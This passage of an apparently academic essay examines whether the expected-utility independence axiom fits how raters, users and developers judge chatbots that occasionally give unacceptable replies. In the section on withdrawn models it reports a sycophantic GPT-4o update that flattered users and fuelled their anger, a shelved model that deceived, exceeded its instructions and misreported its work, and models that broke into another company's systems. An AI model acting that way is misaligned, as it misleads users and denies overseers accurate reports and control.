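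These results don't rule out that people judge writers by averaging. Even if they do, a 1 to 5 scale can mislead, because the step from 1 to 2 may mean more to a reader than the step from 4 to 5. The study also provides little evidence about rare failures, because each person read only five stories per writer. If a writer produces something unacceptable 1% of the time, about 95% of readers will see no example of it.

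### Testing the axiom on language models

One of the first attempts, *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023), was very small. It told ChatGPT that the user preferred a watch to an egg, then offered two bets, one for the watch and one for the egg, each with an equal chance of a computer instead. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch. The prompt supplied the preference, so this tested whether ChatGPT could apply the axiom on someone else's behalf.

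Some later tests with similar names check whether a preference between two options changes when other options are available, rather than when both are mixed with the same third option. *STEER* (2024), a large benchmark of economic reasoning, has an item called "independence over lotteries", but defines it as keeping the same preference "regardless of the presence of other alternatives", which is closer to independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested that axiom on twelve models choosing between investments. Adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, though the order mostly stayed the same.

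In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They scored independence as the share of cases in which a model's preference between two options stayed the same after both were mixed with the same third option. They report that models do better when they reason at length before answering.

In their example, a model that prefers $30 to $20 must choose between these options:

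- a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

The prompt also tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues say they needed to know the order of the options before constructing the mixtures. But this instruction gives the question a correct answer, which the model can find by comparing averages of $23.40 and $16.70, or just by noticing that the first option offers the same chance of a bigger prize and is otherwise identical. Someone who distorted probabilities, and so violated independence in Allais's problem, would also pass this test. The $10 prize is also disappointing rather than unacceptable.

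It is also unclear how far such answers express preferences. When Tak and colleagues asked models to choose between $20 and $30 without telling them to maximise anything, one model reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent".

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes a more systematic approach, which is to generate many artificial choices, such as how to divide a budget between investments, and measure how far a model's answers are from fitting any consistent goal. This needs no human labels, and developers could also use the measure as a penalty in training. Andrews found no existing test of this kind for the joint consistency of a language model's beliefs and preferences. He stresses that a perfectly consistent model may still have terrible goals, and that expected utility may be too narrow a standard.

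If people do apply thresholds to dangerous advice, training a model to satisfy independence would make it misrepresent the preferences of the human raters it replaces.

The most recent evidence suggests that models are moving towards valuing gambles at their average outcome. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of none. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. These choices don't test independence, because none of the questions mixed a common outcome into both options. A utility function with diminishing returns can explain why someone prefers eight certain tokens to the gamble.

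One of their results resembles the problem of unacceptable outputs. When a low result triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, some models seemed to treat the limit as one that must never be crossed. Rewording the question barely changed their answers. But a lexicographic rule, a threshold rule or a very low finite utility could each produce this behaviour, and only choices between mixtures would show which one was responsible.

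These models also differ in how they choose on behalf of people. Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine of them. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious for a person than for itself, valuing the gamble at 7.98 tokens rather than 9.10. Four of the others made no distinction between choosing for themselves, a person or another AI.

Another problem with using language models to repeat Whitfill and Slocum's experiment is that the models' answers may be inconsistent. Ford and colleagues gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotels. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. The two sets of answers should agree, but they persistently didn't, and no single utility function could reproduce them. A language model's answers to a new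 test would be evidence about that model, so we would still have to ask people.

### How to test it directly

The format can come from Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, with C in place of winning nothing. Raters would read A, B and C, confirm that they consider C unacceptable, and answer two questions:

- Should the chatbot give A or B?
- Should it give A with probability p and C otherwise, or B with probability p and C otherwise?

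For p = 0.99, the second question could state that one asker in 100 will get C whichever policy the rater chooses. Another version should list only the probabilities for each policy, since this format produced more violations in the money experiments. The question should also specify whether the policy will answer one person once or a million people, because a rater may treat these differently.

Besides a pair of single replies, the test needs a pair in which one option is already risky, because a threshold rule and distorted probabilities can reverse a preference only in such a pair. For example, the riskier policy could give A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, while the safer one always gives B.

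Researchers should vary the common chance of C widely, for example using 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 90%. Small chances are closest to those in real chatbot use and would reveal any strict limit on risk. The common-ratio effect is strongest when the common chance is large.

The rules described earlier make different predictions. The table assumes a limit of 2% for the threshold rule.

| Rule | Clear reply (A) or vague reply (B) | Riskier policy or safer policy |
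|---|---|---|
| Average score, with a very low score for C | A at every chance of C | The same policy at every chance of C |
| Lexicographic rule | A at every chance of C | Always the safer policy |
| Threshold rule | A, then no preference above 2% | The riskier policy, then the safer one above about 1%, then no preference above 2% |
| One charge for any chance of C | A at every chance of C | The safer policy, then the riskier one as soon as both can fail |
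| C has a utility of minus infinity | A, then no preference at any chance of C | The safer policy, then no preference at any chance of C |
| Rank-dependent utility | A at every chance of C | Possibly the safer policy, then the riskier one as C becomes more likely |

A control condition would replace C everywhere with a poor but acceptable reply, such as one that ignores the question. Under rank-dependent utility, the switch to the riskier policy could still happen, because it comes from the probabilities. Under the other rules that violate independence, the switch should disappear, because the reply is no longer unacceptable.

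None of these rules predicts a switch from A to B in the first pair. If raters switch, the most likely explanation is that C has made them distrust A, which the trust check described earlier would reveal. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the common-ratio pattern needn't violate independence if people care about what they would have received from the option they turned down, so the researchers should also tell raters that nobody will find out what the other policy would have said.

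#### Noise, indifference and refusal

Each rater should face each type of choice many times, across different prompts. The noisy raters described earlier, who choose A over B 88% of the time, would choose the mixture with A 55% of the time when the chance of C is 90%, and 86% of the time when it is 10%. A rater with no preference would choose it 50% of the time either way. About 15 choices are usually enough to distinguish 86% from 50%, but distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 800. Researchers testing whether adding C erases a preference should therefore concentrate on mixtures with a small chance of C. When C is likely, a clear reversal would be informative, but an even split would not.

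The test should also let raters say that two mixtures are equally good, or that they can't rank them, before asking which they would release if they had to choose. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns that an Allais pattern in people's choices doesn't by itself show which axiom has failed. On an analysis it attributes to Levi, the chooser hasn't fully ranked the options, so independence may still hold. A rater who prefers A to B violates independence if they call the mixtures equally good, but violates completeness instead if they can't rank them.

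Showing samples from each policy wouldn't be a good substitute for stating the probabilities. In an experiment with generated images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that people who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly sure which system was better, probably because they didn't imagine how much each system's other images might vary. If a policy fails once in 100 replies, even several samples usually wouldn't include a failure.

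The choices about dangerous advice would have to be hypothetical, since researchers can't give such advice to patients. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that hypothetical choices about risk don't predict real ones, and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. Choices in the control condition could have real consequences, though. Raters could bring their own questions and receive an answer from whichever policy they chose, with some chance of a useless reply. Comparing those choices with hypothetical ones about the same policies would show how much the lack of real stakes matters, at least when the worst outcome is a useless reply.

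## What do choices about deployed systems reveal?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. If someone pays an extra $200 for a phone with a better camera, the camera is presumably worth at least $200 to them. To infer this, we need to know which options the person had and what they believed about each. Beliefs matter a great deal with language models, because a person who avoids a chatbot may hate errors or may overestimate how often it makes them.

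Users choose which chatbots to rely on, and companies choose which models to release. These choices between policies have real consequences, unlike the hypothetical questions in a controlled test. But nobody arranges them so that both options carry the same chance of the same unacceptable output.

### Votes on pairs of answers

Arena is a public website that shows users two answers to their prompt, each from a different randomly chosen model. It hides the models' names until after the vote. Users can pick either answer, call a tie, or say both are bad. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 of these votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. Users called a tie in 17% of the votes and rejected both answers in 15%.

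Fradkin and colleagues treat each vote as a choice among three options: answer A, answer B, and neither. For a given user and prompt, the chance of a "both bad" vote is

P(both bad) = e^V₀ / (e^V₀ + e^V_A + e^V_B)

where V_A and V_B are the utilities of the two answers. V₀ is the utility of rejecting both, which is zero for an average prompt.

To estimate how much inaccuracy lowers an answer's utility, they had a language model score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. One answer that scored 0 claimed to have watched a YouTube video and made up when a baseball player came up to bat. The table shows the loss in utility for a typical user, compared with a perfect answer in the same style from the same model. The last column converts that loss into a chance of winning the vote when the user doesn't reject both answers.

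| Accuracy score | Utility lost | Chance of beating a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 0 | 5.2 | 0.5% |

A drop in score from 10 to 5 means a loss of half a point, and a drop from 5 to 0 means a loss of almost five. Only about 1% of answers scored 0, so the chance in the last row is imprecise and could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%.

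Users almost never choose the worst answers, but we can't infer from this whether they consider those answers unacceptable or just very bad. Using the formula doesn't help, because it assigns every answer a finite utility and therefore some chance of being chosen.

Users also vary a lot around the typical user. Fradkin and colleagues' main estimates imply that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy. A version of their model that sorts users into three groups fits the votes better, and in it 17% of users care about accuracy 5.3 times as much as the average. If their losses follow the same curve, these users lose about seven points from an answer that scores 3, more than the typical user loses from one that scores 0. Some of this variation may come from the scoring model's mistakes or from users' tastes changing between prompts.

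#### What "both bad" adds

A vote for one of two answers doesn't reveal whether the winner was any good, but a "both bad" vote reveals that neither was acceptable. "Both bad" votes therefore show roughly the lowest quality a user will accept. The chance of rejection rises gradually as the answers get worse. If two perfect answers each have a utility of 1.2, then by the formula above a typical user rejects both 13% of the time. That rises to 22% if one of the answers instead scores 1 for accuracy, and to 73% if both do.

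When a user sees two answers side by side, one good answer is usually enough, because the user can keep the better one. With a mixture, the user gets only the answer the model draws. A user who votes for a good answer shown beside a dangerous one might still refuse a chatbot that gives each answer half the time.

A "both bad" vote also does not record which answer the user disliked less. A user who rejects both answers may still prefer one, just as a developer who would release neither of two mixtures may still rank them.

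Choosing a model means choosing a lottery over answers. Differences between models' average scores account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest is variation among answers from the same model. But users on Arena vote after the models have produced their answers, so they never choose between lotteries. Fradkin and colleagues then value each model at the average utility of its answers, which assumes independence rather than testing it.

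People choose between lotteries when they decide which chatbots to use. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users for *Beyond Benchmarks*, recruiting mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Invented facts and content filtering were the most common complaints, yet about 80% used a chatbot daily or almost daily. People who keep using a product they know makes things up don't treat every chance of a false answer as disqualifying, though their tolerance might not extend to dangerous medical advice.

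### Bids for a tool that makes mistakes

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people had to value an AI tool before they knew whether it would work for them. Their average bid for a chance at $0.50 was $0.27 after one error in ten attempts, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

The bidding rules gave participants a reason to bid what using the tool was worth to them. Each participant started with a fixed sum of money, and the computer drew a random price for each task. Anyone who bid at least that much paid the price drawn, not their bid, and used the tool. Bidding more than the tool was worth to them could only lead to overpaying, and bidding less could only mean missing a good deal. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, so they didn't have to remember it.

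Independence makes utility linear in probability, and with only 50 cents at stake, utility should be nearly linear in money too. Equal increases in the error rate should therefore reduce bids by equal amounts. Anthis and colleagues report drops of $0.03 and $0.02, each with a standard error of about $0.01. These results are consistent with equal drops, but also with quite unequal ones. If the three averages are equally precise, the difference between the two drops has a standard error of about $0.02, so the first drop could easily have been twice the second.

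The small size of the drops is more surprising. Two extra errors in ten attempts should lower the value of the chance by $0.10. Rank-dependent utility, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimated weights, predicts bids of about $0.36, $0.27 and $0.21. The predicted drops of $0.09 and $0.06 are also much larger than the real ones.

Participants may not have believed that the tool's record applied to them, since they had to write their own prompts. Suppose someone started with beliefs equivalent to having seen 26 attempts, 40% of them successful. If they updated those beliefs after watching ten more attempts and bid the expected value, they would bid $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. These bids match all three averages, but this is a weak test because the 26 and the 40% were chosen to fit them. Still, the participants' bids may reflect beliefs about the tool rather than attitudes to risk.

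The experiment also had no group that saw zero errors. Extending the line back to zero errors gives a bid of about $0.29. If people would actually bid $0.40 for an error-free tool, the first error would lower bids far more than later ones. That would matter because theories that violate independence often give certainty special weight. Participants also lost at most the few cents they had paid when the tool failed, so the experiment included no outcome that was unacceptable in the way dangerous medical advice is.

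### Why an averaging user may fear rare failures

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how a user who maximises expected utility can refuse a chatbot with excellent average performance because it occasionally fails badly. Such a refusal therefore need not violate independence.

In Gans's model, tasks lie along a line. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points and guesses in between, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of wide gaps. The user's payoff from relying on it for task x is

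U(x) = 1 − σ²(x) / q

where σ²(x) is the expected squared error on that task and q is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when the stakes are high. Not using the system is worth 0. Because the payoff depends on squared error, a mistake three times as large costs nine times as much. A few big mistakes can therefore outweigh many good answers, without any violation of the axiom.

Users also run into the wide gaps more often than the average gap suggests. Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on eight-metre spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who will accept an average of at most six metres should refuse to cross, even though the bridge's average span is within that limit.

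Tasks are likewise more likely to fall in wide gaps, because wide gaps contain more of them. If the known points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap around a user's task is twice the average gap overall. The expected error doubles too, so the user should adopt the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ). An evaluator who gave every gap equal weight would recommend it at half that tolerance, 1/(6λ). An observer who trusted the evaluator might conclude that users exaggerate small risks, even though the users averaged correctly over the tasks they face. The discrepancy would disappear if the evaluator sampled tasks the way users do.

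The model assumes that users can't tell which answers are unreliable. Users who can tell will ignore those answers and keep the rest. By Gans's formula, they get about a third of the value of a perfect system at the tolerance where users who can't tell gain nothing by adopting the system. A doctor might therefore use a chatbot that a patient should avoid, because the doctor would notice the dangerous advice about warfarin. Their different choices needn't reflect different attitudes to risk.

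Gans offers a theory rather than data about users, but the theory illustrates a general problem with inferring thresholds from behaviour. The user switches abruptly from refusing the system to using it, even though the system's value changes smoothly with its error. Every yes-or-no decision has a cutoff like this, including a developer's decision about whether to release a model.

### Models that OpenAI withdrew or shelved

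On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

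OpenAI learned a lot between releasing the update and withdrawing it, so the reversal need not mean that an unacceptable trait overrode a good average. A developer who averages, with a heavy penalty for sycophancy, would release the update if sycophancy seemed rare and withdraw it after finding that it was common. The case does show that OpenAI's preferences differ from its users' ratings, because it withdrew a model that those ratings favoured.

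Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (An A/B test gives different users different versions and compares the results.) Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress rather than to block releases. By 2026, OpenAI also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them. Such a test works as a threshold rule, because a model's other qualities can't make up for failing it.

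OpenAI applied its standards to a stronger model in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to exceed its instructions, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

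The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a fixed limit. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Jain also said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done. That sounds more like comparing the new model with the old one.

Averaging quality and failures could lead to the same decision as setting a maximum failure rate. Suppose a developer shelves a new model that scores 5 points higher on quality but fails one percentage point more often. If the developer averages, we can infer that an extra percentage point of failures outweighs 5 points of quality, but we can't put an upper limit on its weight. A maximum failure rate between the two models' rates would explain the decision equally well.

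### Written limits

Companies also publish rules, which might reveal more than a single decision does. In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it could deploy only models whose risk scored "medium" or below after safety measures. Its revised *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, instead bars the release of models with "High" capabilities in dangerous areas until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks.

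These rules resemble thresholds, but they limit how much severe harm a model could enable, not the share of its replies that are unacceptable. They also leave room for judgement, since an internal group advises on whether a model is safe enough and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject that advice.

The limits can also change. OpenAI's framework says the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A developer who averages would do this, because holding back prevents less harm once the danger is available elsewhere. But OpenAI also says that no adjustment may meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, so the rule could still be a fixed limit on the harm that OpenAI adds. In August 2026 the company called its original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI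 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If the limit changes between two decisions, a difference between them doesn't show that the developer violated the axiom.

OpenAI's releases are better evidence against the lexicographic rule, which puts risk ahead of quality however small the risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI did more testing and released the model in September. Withholding it would presumably have been safer, unless OpenAI thought that rivals would release something worse instead. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, a failure that affected one in ten million each week would affect 50 people, and a developer who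 ranked risk first would never accept that for the sake of better answers.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are firmer. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how Claude should behave and includes a few "hard constraints". For example, Claude must never provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026), however much the user would benefit.

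However, a rule about what Claude should do in a conversation is different from a rule about when Anthropic should release Claude. Training can make a forbidden output extremely unlikely without making it impossible. By releasing the model, Anthropic accepts some chance of an output that its constitution forbids.

Anthropic also gives practical reasons for its hard constraints. Firm rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", although they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. A developer who maximizes expected utility could adopt firm rules for the same reasons. Suppose an exception would be justified in one of every 10,000 requests about dangerous pathogens, with a gain of 1 unit of utility each time. Suppose also that once in every million requests, an attacker fools a model that makes exceptions, causing a loss of 1 million units. Over a million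 requests, making exceptions would produce a gain of 100 units and a loss of 1 million, so refusing every time has the higher expected utility.

### The law, reputation and scale

Legal penalties can make a company behave as if it had a threshold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. If a regulator fined any company whose model failed more than 2% of the time, a company that cared only about expected profit might reject every model above that rate. Its choices would violate independence if we described the outcomes only as outputs, but not if we included the fine, because crossing the limit changes what the company receives.

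Reputation could have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, which would make a scandal especially expensive. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI pausing some work while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue. The two companies may have had the same attitude to risk but different beliefs about their safeguards.

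The number of replies also matters. Suppose one dangerous reply causes a scandal with a loss of 10, and further dangerous replies add nothing to that loss. The developer's current model never gives a dangerous reply. A better model would otherwise be worth 1 more, but it gives a dangerous reply once in a million on average. Over a million replies, the better model has a 63% chance of causing the scandal, for an expected loss of 6.3, so the developer keeps the current model.

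Now suppose both models rely on a faulty search tool that causes a dangerous reply once in 100,000. Over a million replies, a scandal is more than 99.99% likely with either model, so the developer may as well use the better one, which reverses the original preference.

The developer is maximising expected utility over the whole deployment, so this looks like a violation of independence only if we compare the models' chances of failure on a single reply. At the level of the deployment, independence applies to mixtures in which a single draw decides whether the entire deployment goes ahead or something else replaces it. The search tool doesn't create such a mixture, because it gives every reply its own chance of failing.

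### Decisions that would separate the rules

Several decisions by the same developer could rule out explanations that one decision can't. Suppose a developer's current model has a quality score of 80. The developer might average over outcomes, subtracting 10 points of quality for each percentage point of failures. Or they might reject any model that fails more than 2% of the time and choose the highest-quality model among the rest.

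| New model's quality | New model's failure rate | Current model's failure rate | Developer who averages | Developer with a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 1.5% | 1% | Keeps the current model | Releases the new one |
| 98 | 2.5% | 1% | Releases the new one | Keeps the current model |
| 86 | 1.5% | 1% | Releases the new one | Releases the new one |
| 86 | 2.2% | 1.7% | Releases the new one | Keeps the current model |

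We wouldn't need to know the size of the penalty in advance. If a developer releases the model that scores 83, the penalty for each percentage point of failures must be less than 6 points of quality, because 3 extra points were enough to justify half a percentage point. If the same developer refuses the model that scores 98, the penalty must be more than 12 points, so no fixed penalty fits both decisions. This assumes that every point of quality is worth the same, though. If going from 83 to 98 matters less to the developer than going from 80 to 83, averaging could still explain the pattern.

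The last two rows avoid that problem and come closest to testing independence. The quality scores stay the same, and a shared fault adds 0.7 percentage points to both failure rates. A developer who averages makes the same choice as before, while one with a limit becomes stricter. A developer who fears only the first scandal would become more willing to release the riskier model, as in the search-tool example.

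Finding such cases would require the developer's estimates from before each decision, including estimates for models it rejected. Those for rejected models are the hardest to get, because OpenAI's promise to publish its risk findings with each frontier release doesn't cover models it never releases. Someone with access to a company's internal reviews could look for a fault that affected two candidate models equally, such as a newly discovered prompt that gets around both models' safeguards, and check whether the company changed its choice between them.

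## Is it a mistake to violate the axiom?

Allais meant his problem to show what reasonable people may choose. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was arguing about "the rational man" and not "the real man". If Allais was right, a reasonable developer can have preferences that no average score represents. If he was wrong, a developer who violates the axiom should reconsider their preferences before changing how they train the model.

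### Outcomes that never meet

Samuelson began as a severe critic of expected utility theory, according to *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016). The statistician Leonard Savage changed Samuelson's mind in 1950, at first with an argument about bets that guarantee a loss. Fishburn and Wakker report that Samuelson soon came to prefer the argument from mutual exclusivity.

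In the warfarin example, anyone who gets the dangerous answer (C) would have got it under either policy. The choice between the clear answer (A) and the vague one (B) therefore matters only when C doesn't occur, and in those cases A is better.

Savage turned the same thought into his "sure-thing principle". In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

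A critic can accept that a gamble's outcomes never occur together and still reject the axiom. According to HET Website, the axiom rules out complementarity between lotteries, not between outcomes. For example, a person may care whether a gamble has a guaranteed minimum, which depends on all its possible outcomes. Samuelson's argument doesn't show that caring about this is a mistake.

### A choice in two stages

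The economist Peter Hammond's argument puts the choice between A and B after the draw that could have produced C. His *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) represents decisions as trees, with some branches that the chooser picks and others that chance picks. A small tree is enough here:

1. A draw produces C with probability 1.5%.
2. If C doesn't appear, the developer picks policy A or policy B.

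The developer in the earlier example has a 2% limit on risk. For this developer, policy A is better but fails 1% of the time, while policy B never fails. Before the draw, planning to pick A means a total risk of 2.49%, which is over the limit, so the developer plans to pick B. But if C doesn't appear, the remaining risk is 1% with A and zero with B. Both are within the limit, so the developer now prefers A.

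*On The Independence Axiom* sets out the two conditions that rule out this conflict. Dynamic consistency means following through on the plan. Consequentialism, in a technical sense, means judging options only by what can still happen. Someone who prefers A to B and meets the second condition will pick A once C is out of the picture, whatever C was. To meet the first condition as well, they must have planned to pick A, so they must have preferred the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C. This is what independence requires. (The argument also assumes that a plan is worth the same as a single lottery with the same final probabilities.)

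Hammond has since recast the argument as one about avoiding consequences that people can predict they will regret. Hammond considers the new version an improvement and again derives independence in it.

#### Paying for nothing

A money pump is a set of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have had for free. Johan Gustafsson describes one for people who violate independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In the warfarin case, a supplier might offer the developer, for a small fee, a contract that rules out policy A before the draw. The developer pays because they know that without the contract they will pick A if C doesn't appear, which would put the total risk over the limit. They could have had the same result for free by refusing the contract and then picking B.

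Nobody tricks the developer, who knows about every offer from the start. Predicting their own later choice is what makes them pay.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) makes a related argument that doesn't involve payments. It assumes that people should never follow a plan if they prefer what another available plan offers. Before the draw, the developer prefers the plan to pick B, so they shouldn't follow the plan to pick A. After the draw, they prefer A, so they shouldn't pick B. There are no other plans, so the developer breaks the rule whatever they do. The paper's only other assumption is that someone with rational preferences is never forced to break this rule.

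Allais's own pattern needs a different decision tree, which Gustafsson adapts from a 1968 textbook by Howard Raiffa. A coin toss decides which of Allais's two choices someone faces. On heads they take the certain $1 million, and on tails they take the 10% chance of $5 million. They strictly prefer these options, so they would pay a small fee for either one. Before the toss, they therefore have a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the fee. Taking the other option in both cases gives the same chances without the fee.

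### Erasing a preference

Gustafsson's argument from two assumptions rules out reversals, but not cases in which mixing in C turns a preference into indifference. A developer who prefers A to B but likes both plans equally before the draw can plan to pick A and then pick it without conflict.

Gustafsson illustrates the gap with an invented theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling". A lottery is worth its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, but never less than zero. A half-and-half mixture of a good outcome and a cancelling one is therefore worth zero, and so is a half-and-half mixture of a neutral outcome and a cancelling one. He calls the theory implausible, but it resembles the value of being offered a model that one is free not to release, since an offer that can be refused is never worth less than zero.

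To rule out erased preferences, Gustafsson needs more assumptions, including completeness and transitivity. He also assumes that anyone who prefers A to B would still prefer a very slightly worse version, A⁻. The last addition is a dominance principle, that replacing an outcome with a better one of the same probability improves a lottery. The steps are then:

- The developer prefers A⁻ to B.
- By dominance, the mixture with A is better than the mixture with A⁻.
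- The mixture with B is as good as the mixture with A, so it is also better than the mixture with A⁻.

The developer therefore prefers A⁻ to B but reverses that preference when each is mixed with C, and the two-stage tree applies again.

If A and B are single replies, dominance is enough to show that the violation is a mistake, without a decision tree. The two mixtures are identical except that one has a better reply in place of a worse one. A developer who is indifferent between them because both carry a 10% chance of C is rejecting dominance, which is much harder to reject than independence. Gustafsson notes that even the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends violations of independence, accepts a stronger dominance principle than this one. So one of the hardest violations to defend is also the one that seems most natural for chatbots, where an unacceptable output makes people stop caring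 how good the other replies are. Reversals between policies that differ in risk are easier to defend, because neither mixture dominates the other.

None of these arguments applies to the lexicographic rule, because it satisfies independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* instead criticises the rule for violating continuity. Someone who thinks no benefit justifies any chance of C would pay a fixed sum to remove a one in a trillion chance of it, and the same sum to remove a chance a million times smaller. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money pump, because the person does get something for their money. Hammond's own approach can even lead to a lexicographic theory. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, he extends his trees to include infinitely small probabilities and again derives independence.

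### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a way to avoid money pumps in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A "resolute" chooser picks the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out, even if another option looks better later. The developer with the 2% limit would plan to pick B and then pick it, and so would have no reason to buy the supplier's contract. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this to keeping a commitment that was worth making but has since become hard to keep.

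*Money-Pump Arguments* considers three possibilities for the resolute developer once C has failed to appear. If they still prefer A, they are choosing against their own preference. If making the plan has changed their preference to B, they have escaped the pump by giving up the preferences they were supposed to be defending. If the plan makes it impossible to pick A, then binding themselves to the plan was an additional option that the tree left out, and someone could charge for it.

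The developer might instead value keeping to a plan for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons for it are gone. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action and not to the whole sequence. Isaac Levi went further and held that arguments based on a sequence of choices are invalid. Rabinowicz disputes this in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006).

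In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, its author replies to Gustafsson that a resolute chooser's preferences are about the whole course of events and never change. For the developer, this would mean wanting the total chance of C, counted from the start, to stay below 2%. That is consistent, but it gives weight to a danger that has already passed. Suppose two developers face the same choice between A and B, with the same users and the same risks ahead. It would be odd for one to pick B only because an earlier draw could have done harm but didn't.

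### The shape of a whole gamble

Buchak defends people who care about what she calls global properties of a gamble, such as its worst outcome or how widely its outcomes are spread. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book of that name, she objects that expected utility theory considers only local properties, meaning each outcome and its probability. To value a gamble, she starts with its worst outcome, x₁, and adds the improvements one at a time:

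u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, p₃ is the chance of getting x₃ or better, and r reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to improvements they might not get.

Buchak uses the mathematics of rank-dependent utility but presents it as a theory of rational choice. In her view, r represents how far a chance of doing better can make up for a chance of doing worse, and people can reasonably disagree about that without misjudging any probability.

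Suppose that in Allais's problem winning nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2, with r(p) = p². The certain million is then worth 1, and the riskier option is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the person takes the certain million. In the second choice, the person takes the 10% chance of $5 million, which is worth 0.02, over the 11% chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.0121. Allais considered both of these choices reasonable. Someone who maximised expected utility with the same utilities would take the riskier option each time.

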